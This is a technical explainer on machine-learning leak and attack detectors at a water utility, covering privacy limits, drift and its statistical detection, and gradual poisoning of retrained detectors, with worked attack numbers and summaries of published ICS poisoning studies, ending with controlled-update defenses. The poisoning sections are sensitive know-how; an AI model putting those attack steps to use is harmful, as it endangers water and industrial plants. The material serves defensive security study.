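Differential privacy hides whatever would change if one protected unit were missing from the training data. The unit can be a single reading, a short event or everything that one customer contributed. If the waterworks protects events of up to two hours, an outsider cannot tell from the model whether staff flushed the tank on a particular Tuesday.

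The same guarantee does not hide that they flush it every Tuesday. Removing one flush from a year of data leaves 51 others, so the model still learns the habit. The pump's start and stop levels are even more obvious because they recur several times a day. An attacker planning damage would want this information, but a detector has to learn it to be useful.

A larger unit helps if many plants share a model. A vendor could train a leak detector on data from 300 utilities and treat each utility's archive as one unit. With a small *ε*, the model would be almost the same without the waterworks' archive, so it could reveal very little about that plant's pump limits or flushing days. If the waterworks is the only source of data, the same guarantee would require a detector that hardly depends on its data, so it could not recognise a leak there.

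Designers can sometimes narrow down what has to stay secret. Fernandes and colleagues cite a method that adds noise to a system's inputs to protect the matrix describing how the parts of a network are connected. Where designers can't do this, a waterworks with its own detector has to restrict who can query or copy the model, and its contract should require the provider to delete trained models along with the readings.

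## How deployed models drift without an attacker

A model can drift even if its training data was clean and nobody has tampered with the model since. At a waterworks, for example, pumps wear, sensors age and the town grows, while the leak detector still applies what it learned from a year of old readings. The detector can also change when someone retrains or replaces it.

### Changed inputs and changed relationships

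Let *x* be what a model receives and *y* what it has to predict. The probability of seeing the two together is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

P(*x*) describes how often each input occurs, and P(*y* | *x*) how likely each outcome is for a given input. Either can change.

Suppose the waterworks forecasts the town's daily water use from the day's highest temperature. The training data ended at 33 degrees, and a heatwave brings 38, so P(*x*) has changed. People may respond to heat just as they did before, but the model has to extrapolate. The next year a bottling plant opens, and the town uses 20% more water at every temperature. The inputs are ordinary that year, but P(*y* | *x*) has changed, so the forecast is too low all year.

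Researchers often call the first form data drift or covariate shift and the second concept drift, but usage varies. The NSA, for example, defines data drift as a change in the inputs, yet lists a changed relationship between inputs and outputs as one of its causes.

The form of drift can also depend on what the plant measures. In the heatwave, the town draws 1.5 centimetres a minute from the tank instead of 1, so the level rises more slowly while the pump runs. For a detector that receives only the level and the pump state, the same inputs now lead to a different outcome. If the detector also receives an outflow reading, the heatwave is only an unusual input.

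### Common causes

| Cause | At the waterworks | What changes in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Worn or new equipment | The worn pump adds 2.9 centimetres a minute instead of 3 | The relationship |
| Changed operation | Staff set the PLC to stop the pump at 3.5 metres instead of 4 | The inputs |
| Unusual demand | A heatwave raises water use by half | The inputs, or the relationship if nothing measures the outflow |
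| Changed data format | After a software update, the historian sends levels in millimetres | The inputs, all at once |
| Ageing sensor | The level sensor reads 20 centimetres too high | Nothing |

Pump wear causes false alarms if the detector forecasts too far ahead. A forecast one minute ahead is off by 0.1 centimetres, far below the alarm threshold of 5 centimetres. A forecast one hour ahead is off by 6 centimetres, which raises a false alarm during every long pump run, about five times a day. CISA warns that such errors distract operators and can lead to unnecessary shutdowns or further human mistakes.

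The sensor error does not show in the readings because the PLC controls the pump using the same sensor. The PLC still starts the pump at a measured 2.00 metres and stops it at 4.00, but the true levels are now 1.80 and 3.80, so the town has 20 centimetres less water in reserve than the operator's screen shows. The level still rises by 2 centimetres a minute. No calculation on these readings can reveal the error, so somebody has to measure the tank by hand to find it.

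In the best-known case from grid operation, lockdowns in the spring of 2020 closed offices, schools and factories, so electricity demand fell in many countries and the morning peak came later. Forecasting models trained on earlier years predicted too much demand at first, because their usual inputs, the calendar and the weather, did not reflect the change. Rooftop solar panels cause slower drift, as each year's new panels further reduce what households take from the grid on a sunny day.

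### The drift in the SWaT recordings

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites an example of drift in which two public datasets, recorded on the same testbed at different times, reportedly differed so much that a detector trained on the older one became useless. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) repeats the claim. Both papers say that retraining on the new data solved the problem.

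Both cite a study of the SWaT water-treatment data by Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), which appeared at a conference in 2020 as *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*. The conference version supports a weaker claim. It compares seven days of normal operation with the next four days of the same recording, when researchers carried out 36 attacks. Even with the attack data removed, several measurements behaved differently in the last four days. Readings from one sensor, which measures the water's conductivity, soon went outside their range in the training data. A detector could therefore mistake normal operation for an attack.

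Zizzo and colleagues addressed this by dropping the chemical sensors rather than retraining. They kept the flow and level sensors, pumps and valves, which had changed much less. Their detector then monitored 26 measurements and reached an F1 score of 0.856, but it might miss an attack that affects only the water's chemistry.

The conference version shows that normal readings from a single testbed can leave their training range within 11 days. It does not report testing an old detector on a second, later dataset. Kravchik's two papers make a stronger claim, but they cite an earlier version with a different title, so that claim may rest on results that the researchers later left out.

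Some of that change may be the lingering effects of attacks rather than drift. According to Zizzo and colleagues, several attacks disturbed the plant long after they ended, and the dataset labels these after-effects as normal. After one attack, the plant took almost until the next attack to recover.

A test over a longer period would be possible, because *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the dataset page of SUTD, the Singapore university that runs the testbed, lists 136 hours of attack-free operation from June 2017. That is about a year and a half after the recording that most studies use. The page also describes a smaller problem in the older recording, which began while the plant was emptying a storage tank for maintenance. This distorted the first 30 minutes of one level sensor's readings, and SUTD later published a version without those readings.

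Published detector scores can hide drift. Ozbek and colleagues mostly split their records without regard to time, so their training data included normal readings from the later days. Zizzo and colleagues criticise other studies for rescaling the test data using its own averages, which removes much of the difference between the training and test data. A working plant can't do either, because both methods require future readings.

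### Retraining on the results of the model's own advice

Retraining normally corrects drift, but it can also make a good model worse if people have acted on the model's predictions.

Suppose 100 pumps at several utilities vibrate strongly, and 60 of them would fail within a month without repair. Staff act on the model's warnings and repair 54 of these 60 in time. The records then show only six failures among 100 vibrating pumps, so a model retrained on those records estimates the risk of failure at 6% instead of 60%.

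Suppose staff repair a pump only when its estimated risk of failure is above 20%. If the estimate for vibrating pumps is below that, staff ignore the next 100, and 60 fail. A model trained on that month's records puts the risk at 60% again. The estimates swing back and forth although the pumps have not changed.

Leaving the repaired pumps out of the training data still gives a risk that is far too low. Six of the remaining 46 pumps failed, or 13%, because staff had already repaired most of the pumps that were about to fail. To measure the true risk, they would have to leave a random selection of vibrating pumps unrepaired, which few utilities would accept for important equipment.

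Demand forecasts can change the data later used to retrain the model. If a grid operator responds to a forecast of a dangerous evening peak by paying factories to shut down for two hours, the records show ordinary demand that evening. A model retrained on those records may learn that such days are harmless.

An anomaly detector also influences its later training data if engineers retrain it only on readings that raised no alarm, as Kravchik and colleagues assume in their experiments. This keeps obvious attacks out, but it also removes unusual normal readings. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at each update so that 1% of the retained readings would exceed it. The first version flags 1% of normal readings and the second about 2%. After *n* versions the share is

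1 − 0.99ⁿ

or about 10% for the eleventh, even though the plant has stayed the same.

Retraining can also make a real fault look normal. A small leak that drains 0.1 centimetres of water a minute from the tank adds up to 144 centimetres a day. A detector retrained every month may learn to treat this loss as part of the town's demand and stop raising alarms while the leak continues.

### Training on model-generated data

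A model's output can also end up in the training data. If the level sensor fails for a day, software may fill the gap in the historian with forecasts. These are smoother than real readings, so the next model trained on them underestimates how much the level varies.

The effect grows if it repeats. Suppose each generation of a model estimates the variance of a measurement from 100 values that the previous generation produced. With the usual formula, which divides by the number of values, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each time. After 50 generations, about 60% is left. Fresh readings from the plant slow or stop this decline, so a few gaps filled with model output in a year of real data do little harm. The risk is greater for written records if an assistant drafts most repair reports and a later model trains on them.

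### Unannounced updates by a provider

A hosted model can change without any change at the plant. The waterworks sends its readings to the same address as before, but the provider has installed a new version there. The new version may be more accurate on average and still be worse for this waterworks. If its forecasts here are typically 2 centimetres off instead of 1, an alarm threshold that suited the old version will produce more false alarms.

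The waterworks can detect such an update by sending the model the same set of old readings every day and comparing its outputs. If the model is meant to give the same output for the same input, any difference beyond rounding means something has changed at the provider. Monitoring the plant's readings cannot reveal the update, because the readings have not changed.

This is harder with a language model because, as CISA notes, developers usually build in some randomness, so one different answer about pump 2 is weak evidence of drift. The waterworks would have to ask the same questions many times, because a fall from ten correct answers out of 10 to eight could easily be chance. A fall from 95 correct answers out of 100 to 80 is unlikely to be chance.

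### Comparing distributions

The simplest way to measure drift is to compare recent data with the training data. The population stability index (PSI) divides a measurement into ranges and compares the share of records in each:

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

*p*ᵢ is the share of training records in range *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share of recent records. Suppose the waterworks sorts days by water use:

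| Water use | Training data | Recent days | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | 0.063 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change and anything higher a large one. These thresholds come from credit scoring, where banks use the index to compare new loan applicants with earlier ones. They are rules of thumb that are not based on how much worse a model's predictions become, and they do not adjust for the number of records.

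That number matters a great deal. If nothing has changed, a PSI calculated from *n* training records and *m* recent ones, sorted into *k* ranges, still averages about

(*k* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

With three ranges, 365 training days and 30 recent days, the PSI averages 0.072 even without drift, so the result of 0.063 is no evidence of drift. The PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. With 10,000 independent records on each side, a PSI of 0.063 would almost certainly reflect a real change. But neighbouring records resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent records. Seasons also affect the comparison, because July will always differ from a whole year.

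The index also works poorly for new values. If half of the recent readings fall in a range that was empty in the training data, as could happen with a conductivity sensor like the one at SWaT, the formula divides by zero. Software usually replaces the zero with a small number. That range then contributes 3.1 if the number is 0.001 and 4.3 if it is 0.0001, so the result indicates a very large shift, but its exact value means little.

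The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no ranges. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which show the share of readings below each value, and calculates how likely a gap that large would be by chance. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) uses a method based on this test to choose which measurements its detectors monitor. Zizzo and colleagues found that filtering SWaT data in a similar way also removed several physical measurements that their model could predict well, so a changed distribution does not always mean worse predictions.

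With enough data, the test also detects trivial changes. If the waterworks compares a month of level readings with a year of them and treats the readings as independent, even a gap of 0.8 percentage points is significant at the 1% level.

Both methods usually examine one measurement at a time, so they can miss a change in the relationship between measurements. The worn pump still keeps the tank between 2 and 4 metres, and the distribution of levels hardly changes.

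### Tracking errors

The worn pump does show up in the forecast errors. Tracking these errors is the most direct way to measure drift, but it requires knowing the true outcomes. Staff can check a tank level forecast after a minute, but they may have to wait months to check a prediction of pump failure, and they may never find out about a leak that the detector missed.

Small changes are hard to distinguish from noise at first. Suppose the pump's rate has dropped by only 0.05 centimetres a minute, and single forecasts are typically off by 1 centimetre. Averaging the errors over the 480 minutes the pump runs each day reduces the noise to about 1/√480, or 0.05 centimetres. The change is no larger than the noise, so one day's average is not enough to detect it.

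A sequential test adds up the evidence from day to day. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, calculates

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*. Here *e*ₜ is the average amount by which the forecasts were too high on day *t*, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary noise, usually half the change one wants to detect. On a normal day the allowance pulls the sum down towards zero. Once the pump has worn, the sum grows by 0.025 centimetres a day on average.

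Zizzo and colleagues use a similar sum to detect attacks. They subtract the usual error and its standard deviation from each residual and add up what remains over ten time steps. This short window suits sudden events, but detecting pump wear requires a sum that can build up over days.

### Delay and false alarms

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. For the worn pump, with *k* = 0.025 and independent, normally distributed daily errors, the averages are roughly:

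| Threshold *h* | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting the wear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 cm | 118 days | 6 days |
| 0.20 cm | 336 days | 8 days |
| 0.25 cm | 930 days | 10 days |

Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 makes false alarms about eight times rarer but delays detection by four more days. This trade-off is worthwhile for pump wear, which develops over months. Four days would be far too long for a changed data format, but a change from metres to millimetres is so large that the sum would pass any of these thresholds on the first day.

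Testing for drift more often produces more false alarms. If the waterworks runs a drift test with a 1% false-positive rate every minute, it will get about 14 false alarms a day. They would probably come in clusters, because successive tests use mostly the same data. Reducing them to one a year would require a false-positive rate of about 0.0002%, and the test would then miss small changes.

Testing many measurements has the same effect. If a plant tests 44 measurements once a day at the 1% significance level, and the tests are independent, it gets at least one false alarm on 36% of days.

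Kravchik and colleagues describe a common detector design that raises an alarm only if the error stays above the threshold for a whole window of, for example, ten readings. This filters out short spikes, but at the waterworks it would delay every alarm by about ten minutes and miss any disturbance that lasted only five.

A drift alarm doesn't identify its cause. NSA suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to come from an attacker. This is a reasonable first guess, but one of NSA's own examples of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres, is abrupt. An attacker who knows the rule can also evade it by making changes slowly.

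## How an attacker can steer a model through retraining

If a waterworks keeps retraining its detectors on recent readings, an attacker can corrupt them by sending slightly false readings, a method called gradual poisoning. Each false reading stays inside the range that the current detector accepts, so it raises no alarm and enters the next training set. The retrained detector accepts a slightly different range, so the next false reading can go further. Gradual poisoning only requires adding new data, whereas one-off contamination requires false records in a stored training set.

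### Forty-seven retrainings

Suppose the waterworks keeps chlorine solution in a small tank, normally to a depth of 500 millimetres. A simple detector has learned this depth as its mean and accepts any reading within 20 millimetres of it. Each retraining moves the mean 30% of the way towards the average of the new readings.

An attacker who controls the level sensor wants to report 800 millimetres while the tank runs empty. That reading would raise an alarm, so the attacker starts with 520, the highest value the detector accepts. Retraining moves the mean from 500 to 506, which is 30% of the way to the reported value. The detector now accepts readings up to 526, so the attacker reports 526 next.

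| Retraining | Mean before | False reading | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 mm | 520 mm | 506 mm |
| 2 | 506 mm | 526 mm | 512 mm |
| 3 | 512 mm | 532 mm | 518 mm |
| 46 | 770 mm | 790 mm | 776 mm |
| 47 | 776 mm | 796 mm | 782 mm |

After the 47th retraining the detector accepts readings up to 802 millimetres, so 800 passes. In general, if *c* is the learned mean, *r* the accepted distance from it, *κ* the share of the gap that each retraining closes and *A* the reading the attacker wants to pass, the number of retrainings is

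*N* = (*A* − *c* − *r*)/(*κr*), rounded up.

Here that is 280/6, or about 46.7. The attacker needs 97 retrainings if the accepted distance is 10 millimetres instead of 20, and only 22 if it is 40 millimetres.

A detector that retrains every night would accept the false reading in less than seven weeks, but one that retrains every month would take almost four years. The attacker also has to keep forging readings the whole time, because after the fourth retraining the mean is 524 millimetres and a genuine reading of 500 would raise an alarm. If a technician replaced the sensor in the tenth month, the new one would set off alarms at once.

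### An attacker with a tenth of the readings

If the attacker can forge only one reading in ten, the average of the new data is 2 millimetres above the mean instead of 20, and each retraining moves the mean by 0.6 millimetres. The attacker then needs about 467 retrainings.

This figure assumes that the nine genuine readings always lie at the current mean, but they stay near 500 and pull the mean back. Once the mean reaches 502.2, the false readings raise it by a tenth of 20 millimetres and the genuine ones lower it by nine tenths of 2.2 millimetres. Both amounts are about 2 millimetres, so the mean stops there and a reading of 800 never passes. The attacker could reach 800 in 467 retrainings only if the real level happened to rise along with the mean.

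The example leaves out other difficulties for the attacker. If the same sensor controls the refill pump, the pump stops as soon as the false level exceeds its target, and the tank may run dry long before the 47th retraining. Many detectors also compare the level with flows and pump states, so a false level has to fit those. The attacker must also know the threshold precisely, because a reading of 521 on the first day would raise an alarm.

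### Why forgetting old data helps the attacker

The early research concerned computer networks. In ANTIDOTE (2009), Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues studied detectors that use principal component analysis (PCA) to flag unusual traffic in large networks. An attacker who added a little more junk traffic each week could shift what the retrained detector treated as normal, and later hide a flood of traffic meant to overload a target. The researchers called this a boiling-frog attack, after the story of the frog that does not notice slowly heated water, and proposed a more robust form of PCA to counter it.

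In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far such an attacker can get against a detector like the one on the chlorine tank. Their detector learns the mean of its training data, in any number of dimensions, and rejects any point further from that mean than a radius *r*. As in the example, the attacker's best move at each step is to insert a point exactly at the edge of the accepted range, in the desired direction.

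They measure progress as *D*, the distance the mean has moved divided by *r*. In the tank example the mean has to move 280 millimetres, so *D* = 14. If *n* is the number of original training points and *i* the number of false ones, a detector that keeps all its data forever obeys

*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*), so *i* ≥ *n*(e*ᴰ* − 1)

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph found in 2006 that the number of false readings an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance *D*, because each new reading counts for less as the archive grows. With 1,000 original readings and *D* = 14, the attacker needs about 1.2 billion false ones, which would take more than 2,000 years to supply at one a minute.

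A detector that always learns from the same number of readings, dropping an old one for each new one, behaves very differently:

*D* = *i*/*n*

With a window of 1,000 readings, 14,000 false ones are enough to steer the detector, and they arrive in less than ten days if it updates after each reading. If the window held a full year of readings, the attack would take 14 years.

The plant retrains its detector to keep up with changes such as pump wear and growing demand. A detector that never discards old training data is hard for an attacker to steer, but it also hardly adapts to those changes.

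Kloft and Laskov also compared rules for choosing which old point the detector drops. Dropping the oldest point, a random one or the current average all let the attacker advance in proportion to the number of false points. The attacker also advanced steadily when the detector dropped the old point most similar to the new one, a rule that seems safer because it keeps the data varied. They tested this rule in simulations with 100 training points and between 2 and 100 measurements per point. With few measurements, the attacker advanced about as slowly as against a detector that never drops old points, but with many, the attacker advanced faster than when the detector dropped the current average, which is a concern for plant detectors that monitor dozens of sensors.

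### The limit on partial control

For an attacker who supplies a share *ν* of the new data, Kloft and Laskov proved that the expected shift after *i* new points is

E(*D*) = (1 − *q*) × *ν*/(1 − *ν*), where *q* = (1 − (1 − *ν*)/*n*)*ⁱ*

As time passes, *q* shrinks towards zero and the shift approaches *ν*/(1 − *ν*) radii. Patience does not get the attacker beyond that limit. Applied to the chlorine tank, it gives:

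| Share of readings forged | Limit of the average shift | Highest reading accepted at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 mm | 522 mm |
| 50% | 20 mm | 540 mm |
| 80% | 80 mm | 600 mm |
| 90% | 180 mm | 700 mm |
| 95% | 380 mm | 900 mm |

To get 800 millimetres accepted, the attacker would have to forge more than 93% of the readings.

The proof assumes that the detector learns from every genuine reading, even those it would now reject. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial and later replace it with a cap on false alarms. The assumption matters in a plant that retrains only on readings that raised no alarm. An attacker who supplied well over half the readings there could push the mean so far that the detector would reject genuine readings and stop learning from them, and the limit would no longer apply. However, each rejected genuine reading would raise an alarm, giving staff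 many chances to notice.

In a computer network, other users' traffic limits the attacker's share of the data. But an attacker who compromises a level sensor controls every reading of that level, so the result for full control applies to a detector that monitors only this sensor. If the detector also monitors other sensors, their untampered readings may show that something is wrong.

### How the industrial studies set up the attack

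Three studies tested gradual poisoning on data from water systems. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reported that the detector resisted the poisoning. In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues reported successful attacks, and they extended that work in 2022.

All three assume that the attacker controls a sensor, for example by replacing or reprogramming it or by sending false data over its cable, but cannot get into the protected network behind the PLC. The PLC and the detector therefore receive the same false value. The researchers consider this more realistic than earlier studies in which the attacker could send different values to the PLC and the detector. A second sensor beside the first may not help much, because it has the same location and protection, and often the same supplier.

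The detector is an autoencoder that rebuilds short sequences of readings. Its residual at each moment is the largest error among all the measurements.

As in one-off poisoning, the attacker faces a two-level problem. In this case, the attacker must choose false readings so that the detector, once retrained on them, reconstructs the planned attack with as little error as possible. The false readings must not raise an alarm themselves, and the retrained detector must not start flagging normal operation, which would attract attention.

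The studies use two methods to find such readings. Interpolation first tests a sequence halfway between normal operation and the planned attack. If that raises an alarm, it tests smaller steps until one passes. It then retrains the detector on the result and repeats the process from there. The back-gradient method works backwards through the training process to calculate how a small change in each false reading would affect the trained detector's error on the attack. It then adjusts the readings accordingly, usually in smaller steps.

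If the retrained detector flags normal operation, both methods add genuine data until the false alarms stop. Each false sequence, which the researchers call a poisoning sample or point, must also be long. If the signal repeats, the sequence must cover at least one full period, such as a tank filling and emptying, because the detector processes overlapping stretches of time and each false reading appears in several of them.

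### Ten attacks in 2020

Kravchik and Shabtai first tried both methods on artificial waves. Larger attacks needed more false data. An attack that changed the signal by 0.4, when its normal range was −1 to 1, needed more false sequences than the original training set contained. When the detector worked on short overlapping sequences, as plant detectors usually do, neither method could hide a significant attack that went above the wave's normal peak.

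They then took ten sensor attacks from the SWaT recordings. For each attack, the detector monitored the attacked sensor and one related signal. Its threshold was 0.2, on a scale where the training data ran from 0 to 1. Most of the attacks went far outside that range. In one, the false water level was 1.814, and in two attacks on a flow sensor the magnitude was 22.6.

None of the ten could be hidden at full size, so the researchers reduced them. Four then passed:

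| SWaT attack | Original magnitude | Largest magnitude that passed | False sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.893 | 0.551 | 2 |
| 31 | 0.769 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 33 | 0.582 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 36 | 1.213 | 0.41 | 1 |

Attack 31 needed no false sequences because the detector already missed it at that size, so poisoning explains only three of the four successes. Those three failed once the detector monitored two more related signals, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped attack 31. The other six attacks failed even at a magnitude of 0.25. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate because the laws of physics tie the measurements together.

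### Seven attacks in 2021

A year later, Kravchik and colleagues used seven of the ten attacks, all on water-level sensors. The detector watched three or four signals at a time. The table shows how many false sequences the interpolation method needed for each number of successive records the detector processed together. A dash means the method did not succeed within 300 attempts.

| SWaT attack | False water level | 2 records | 10 | 20 | 30 |
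|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises by 1 mm a second | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | Above the danger limit | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 16 | Falls by 1 mm a second | 3 | – | – | – |
| 31 | Below the lower limit | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| 32 | Above the danger limit | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 33 | Above the upper limit | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| 36 | Below the lower danger limit | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

All seven attacks succeeded in at least one setting, and 25 of the 28 combinations worked. The more elaborate back-gradient method succeeded in 20. The researchers suggest that its small steps suit artificial signals, which depend closely on one another, while larger steps work better on the more loosely related sensors in SWaT.

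The detector retrained after each added sequence, so the number of sequences added also indicates how long an attack would last. With monthly retraining, one sequence takes a month and 39 take more than three years.

The threshold was 0.1 for attacks 3, 16 and 31 and 0.2 for the rest. At 0.2, attacks 3 and 16 had needed only one or two sequences, because their slow changes barely disturbed the detector. A threshold of 0.2 is a fifth of a signal's normal range, or 40 centimetres for a tank whose level normally varies between 2 and 4 metres. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could be as low as 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms, so a carefully tuned detector would probably have resisted more often.

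### Why the conclusions differ

The 2021 paper does not discuss the earlier result, but the two set-ups differ in ways that explain much of the disagreement.

The attacks tested in 2021 were smaller than those tested in 2020. In 2020 the researchers used the recorded attack values, some of which were far outside anything in the training data. In 2021 no attack changed a level by more than 1.0, the full width of its normal range, and the set no longer included the flow-sensor attacks with a magnitude of 22.6. A false level can differ from the true one by 1.0 and still be a value found in the detector's training data, as when a full tank appears empty.

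The number of signals does not explain the difference. Attacks 33 and 36 failed in 2020 but succeeded in 2021, although the detector monitored the same four signals (a level, a flow, a valve and a pump) both times.

A more likely reason is how the researchers produced the attack data. SWaT contains only the false levels during an attack, not the true ones, so in 2021 the researchers took recordings of normal operation and changed the level sensor's values as the original attacker had. The pump and valve data in those recordings presumably still showed normal operation. In the recorded attacks used in the 2020 study, the pump and valve had reacted to the false level, which gave the detector more signs of an attack.

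The autoencoder's output range may also have affected the results. In the 2021 study, its last layer could produce values between −1 and 1, while the training data ran from −0.5 to 0.5, so the network could output poisoned values outside the normal range. Both studies took their network from the same earlier paper. If the last layer was the same in the 2020 study, where the data ran from 0 to 1, the network could not output anything above the normal maximum, and no amount of poisoning could have taught the detector to reproduce a level of 1.814.

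The studies' conclusions also differ less than they seem to. Kravchik and colleagues acknowledge that many of their attacks needed more false data than the original training set contained, and both studies report that the detectors have some natural robustness. Together, they suggest that an attacker can hide a moderate false level from a loosely tuned autoencoder, but probably not a reading far outside the sensor's normal range. Both used recordings from a testbed, so neither shows how a working plant or its operators would have responded.

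### Other plants and other detectors in 2022

The 2022 extension added two water-distribution datasets, BATADAL from a simulation and WADI from a physical testbed. In BATADAL, the attacker reported a low tank level to make the tank overflow. Interpolation hid this attack with one false sequence when the detector processed 2 or 10 records together, and with eight when it processed 30. In WADI, the attacker aimed to increase chemical dosing. Interpolation needed one to three false sequences for up to 20 records and failed at 30, where the back-gradient method succeeded with 32 false sequences.

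Kravchik and colleagues also tested, on artificial signals, what happens when the attacker prepares false data on the wrong detector:

- With a different training method, 13 of 32 successful attacks still worked for one alternative and nine for another.
- False data prepared for short sequences usually worked on detectors that processed longer ones, but the reverse rarely held. In these tests all the false data entered the training set at once, without the detector checking it first.
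- With a convolutional network, another type of neural network, in place of the autoencoder, all 70 attempts failed. The false data still reduced the second detector's residuals by a similar amount, though not enough to hide the attack.

Recorded data does not change in response to an attack, so the researchers also used the Tennessee Eastman process, a well-known simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 20 controllers. In one of their four attacks, a flow sensor reads 7 units too high for almost three hours. The controller closes a valve to compensate, and liquid builds up behind it. When the false readings stop, the sensor shows a low flow, the controller opens the valve wide, and the next vessel overfills. The plant then shuts down because of a problem that occurs away from the falsified sensor and after the false readings have ended.

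Poisoning a detector is harder when the plant reacts to the false readings. The controllers corrected small and medium disturbances, while large ones caused an immediate shutdown. The same attack could also end differently if it began at a slightly different time. The researchers had to look for the smallest attack that still worked, because the false readings sent in preparation could otherwise shut the plant down too early. An attacker therefore has to predict both how the plant will respond to each preparatory step and how the detector will learn from it.

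### Research since then

Little work has followed. In their 2026 study of eleven detectors, Ozbek and colleagues still describe corrupted training data for industrial detectors as much less studied than attacks on finished detectors. They cite the 2021 and 2022 papers for poisoning through retraining in industrial systems. They also note that many plants retrain their models on exported archives that someone has reviewed, rather than feeding live readings straight into training. This review gives staff a chance to interrupt the retraining loop, although a false level that raised no alarm may look ordinary to them.

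They did not test how well the eleven detectors would resist gradual poisoning. They contaminated the training data once, with records that did not have to get past an earlier version of the detector. A plant that retrains its detector should therefore not rely on their ranking alone when choosing one.

### What the attacker must know and control

The three industrial studies mostly assume an attacker who knows the detector's design, learned settings, threshold and retraining schedule. The researchers argue that this is reasonable because states often carry out attacks on industrial systems. Kloft and Laskov make a similar assumption because security should not depend on keeping a method secret. They add that an attacker who eavesdrops on the same data can learn roughly what the detector has learned.

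An attacker can get this knowledge more easily if the utility stores its readings and models with an outside provider. With a stolen copy of the detector, the attacker could simulate every retraining in advance. The slowest setting in the 2021 tests took 84 seconds per attempt, so 300 attempts would take about seven hours, which is fast enough if the plant retrains once a week. But the copy goes out of date at the next retraining, and the attacker then has to get the new training data or guess it.

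A wrong guess can make the attack fail because the current detector checks every false reading before it can enter the training data. The 70 failures with a different network suggest that knowing the type of detector is especially important. The retraining schedule matters less because, according to Kravchik and colleagues, an attacker who does not know it can estimate the longest likely interval between retrainings and wait longer than that between steps.

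An attacker would find it harder to do without control of the sensor. The attacker has to keep that control for the whole campaign, while technicians calibrate instruments, the seasons change and operators watch the same false values on their screens. Kravchik and colleagues say that in a long attack, normal drift may undo the poisoning and a person is more likely to notice the attack. In their artificial tests, the methods could make the detector accept any attack within its output range given unlimited time, but a real attacker would have much less time.

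### Gradual poisoning looks like a worn sensor

An ageing sensor can produce the same readings as a careful attacker. Suppose nobody has tampered with the level sensor on the chlorine tank, but it is wearing out, and its readings rise by 6 millimetres between retrainings. The detector's mean also rises, but always lags behind. The table shows the gap between the readings and the mean just before each retraining, alongside the gap that the attacker in the first example creates.

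| Retraining | Gap with a worn sensor | Gap with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 mm | 20 mm |
| 2 | 10.2 mm | 20 mm |
| 3 | 13.1 mm | 20 mm |
| 5 | 16.6 mm | 20 mm |
| 10 | 19.4 mm | 20 mm |

After about ten retrainings, the attacker's readings are almost identical to those from a worn sensor. The attacker can easily remove the early difference by copying the worn sensor's readings from the start. A false reading of 800 millimetres then passes after 49 retrainings instead of 47. No statistical test on this sensor's readings can distinguish the attack from wear, because the readings are the same.

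Ordinary drift tests can still show that something has changed. All the readings lie above the mean, so a CUSUM test would soon raise an alarm in both cases. A test that compares each period only with the one before would measure just 6 millimetres of change, which normal variation could hide.

The attacks in the Tennessee Eastman simulation also resemble common faults. Some added a fixed amount to the true value, as a badly calibrated sensor does, and one held the reading at a single value, as a stuck sensor does. An operator seeing these readings would have good reason to suspect a faulty sensor before an attack.

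Treating the change as wear can help the attacker, because the usual remedy for drift is to retrain more often or give recent data more weight. If the waterworks let each retraining close 60% of the gap instead of 30%, each retraining would move the mean 12 millimetres, and the attacker would need 24 retrainings instead of 47.

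## Controls on monitoring and retraining

An attacker who alters readings gradually can make them look like those of a worn sensor, so a waterworks has to compare them with something the attacker does not control, such as a hand measurement, an old recording or an earlier version of the detection model. With controlled updates, the model never retrains itself, and staff make these comparisons routinely and test each new version before installing it.

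### A controlled update, step by step

Suppose the waterworks updates the detector on its chlorine tank once a month:

| Step | At the waterworks | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarantine | New readings wait 30 days before anyone may train on them | Forged or mislabelled readings from an incident that staff discover within the 30 days |
| 2. Independent measurement | A technician measures the depth with a rod once a week and compares it with the sensor | A sensor that reports false values, whether through wear or an attack |
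| 3. Training | An engineer trains a candidate on a separate computer and records the data and settings | A failed training run, which cannot disturb the detector in service |
| 4. Testing | The candidate processes trusted normal readings and stored recordings of attacks | New false alarms, and attacks that the candidate misses |
| 5. Parallel running | The candidate receives live readings for two weeks, but only the old version's alarms reach the operator | Wrong units, missing signals, slow software |
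| 6. Approval | A second person compares the candidate with the detector as first commissioned | Changes that have built up over many small updates |
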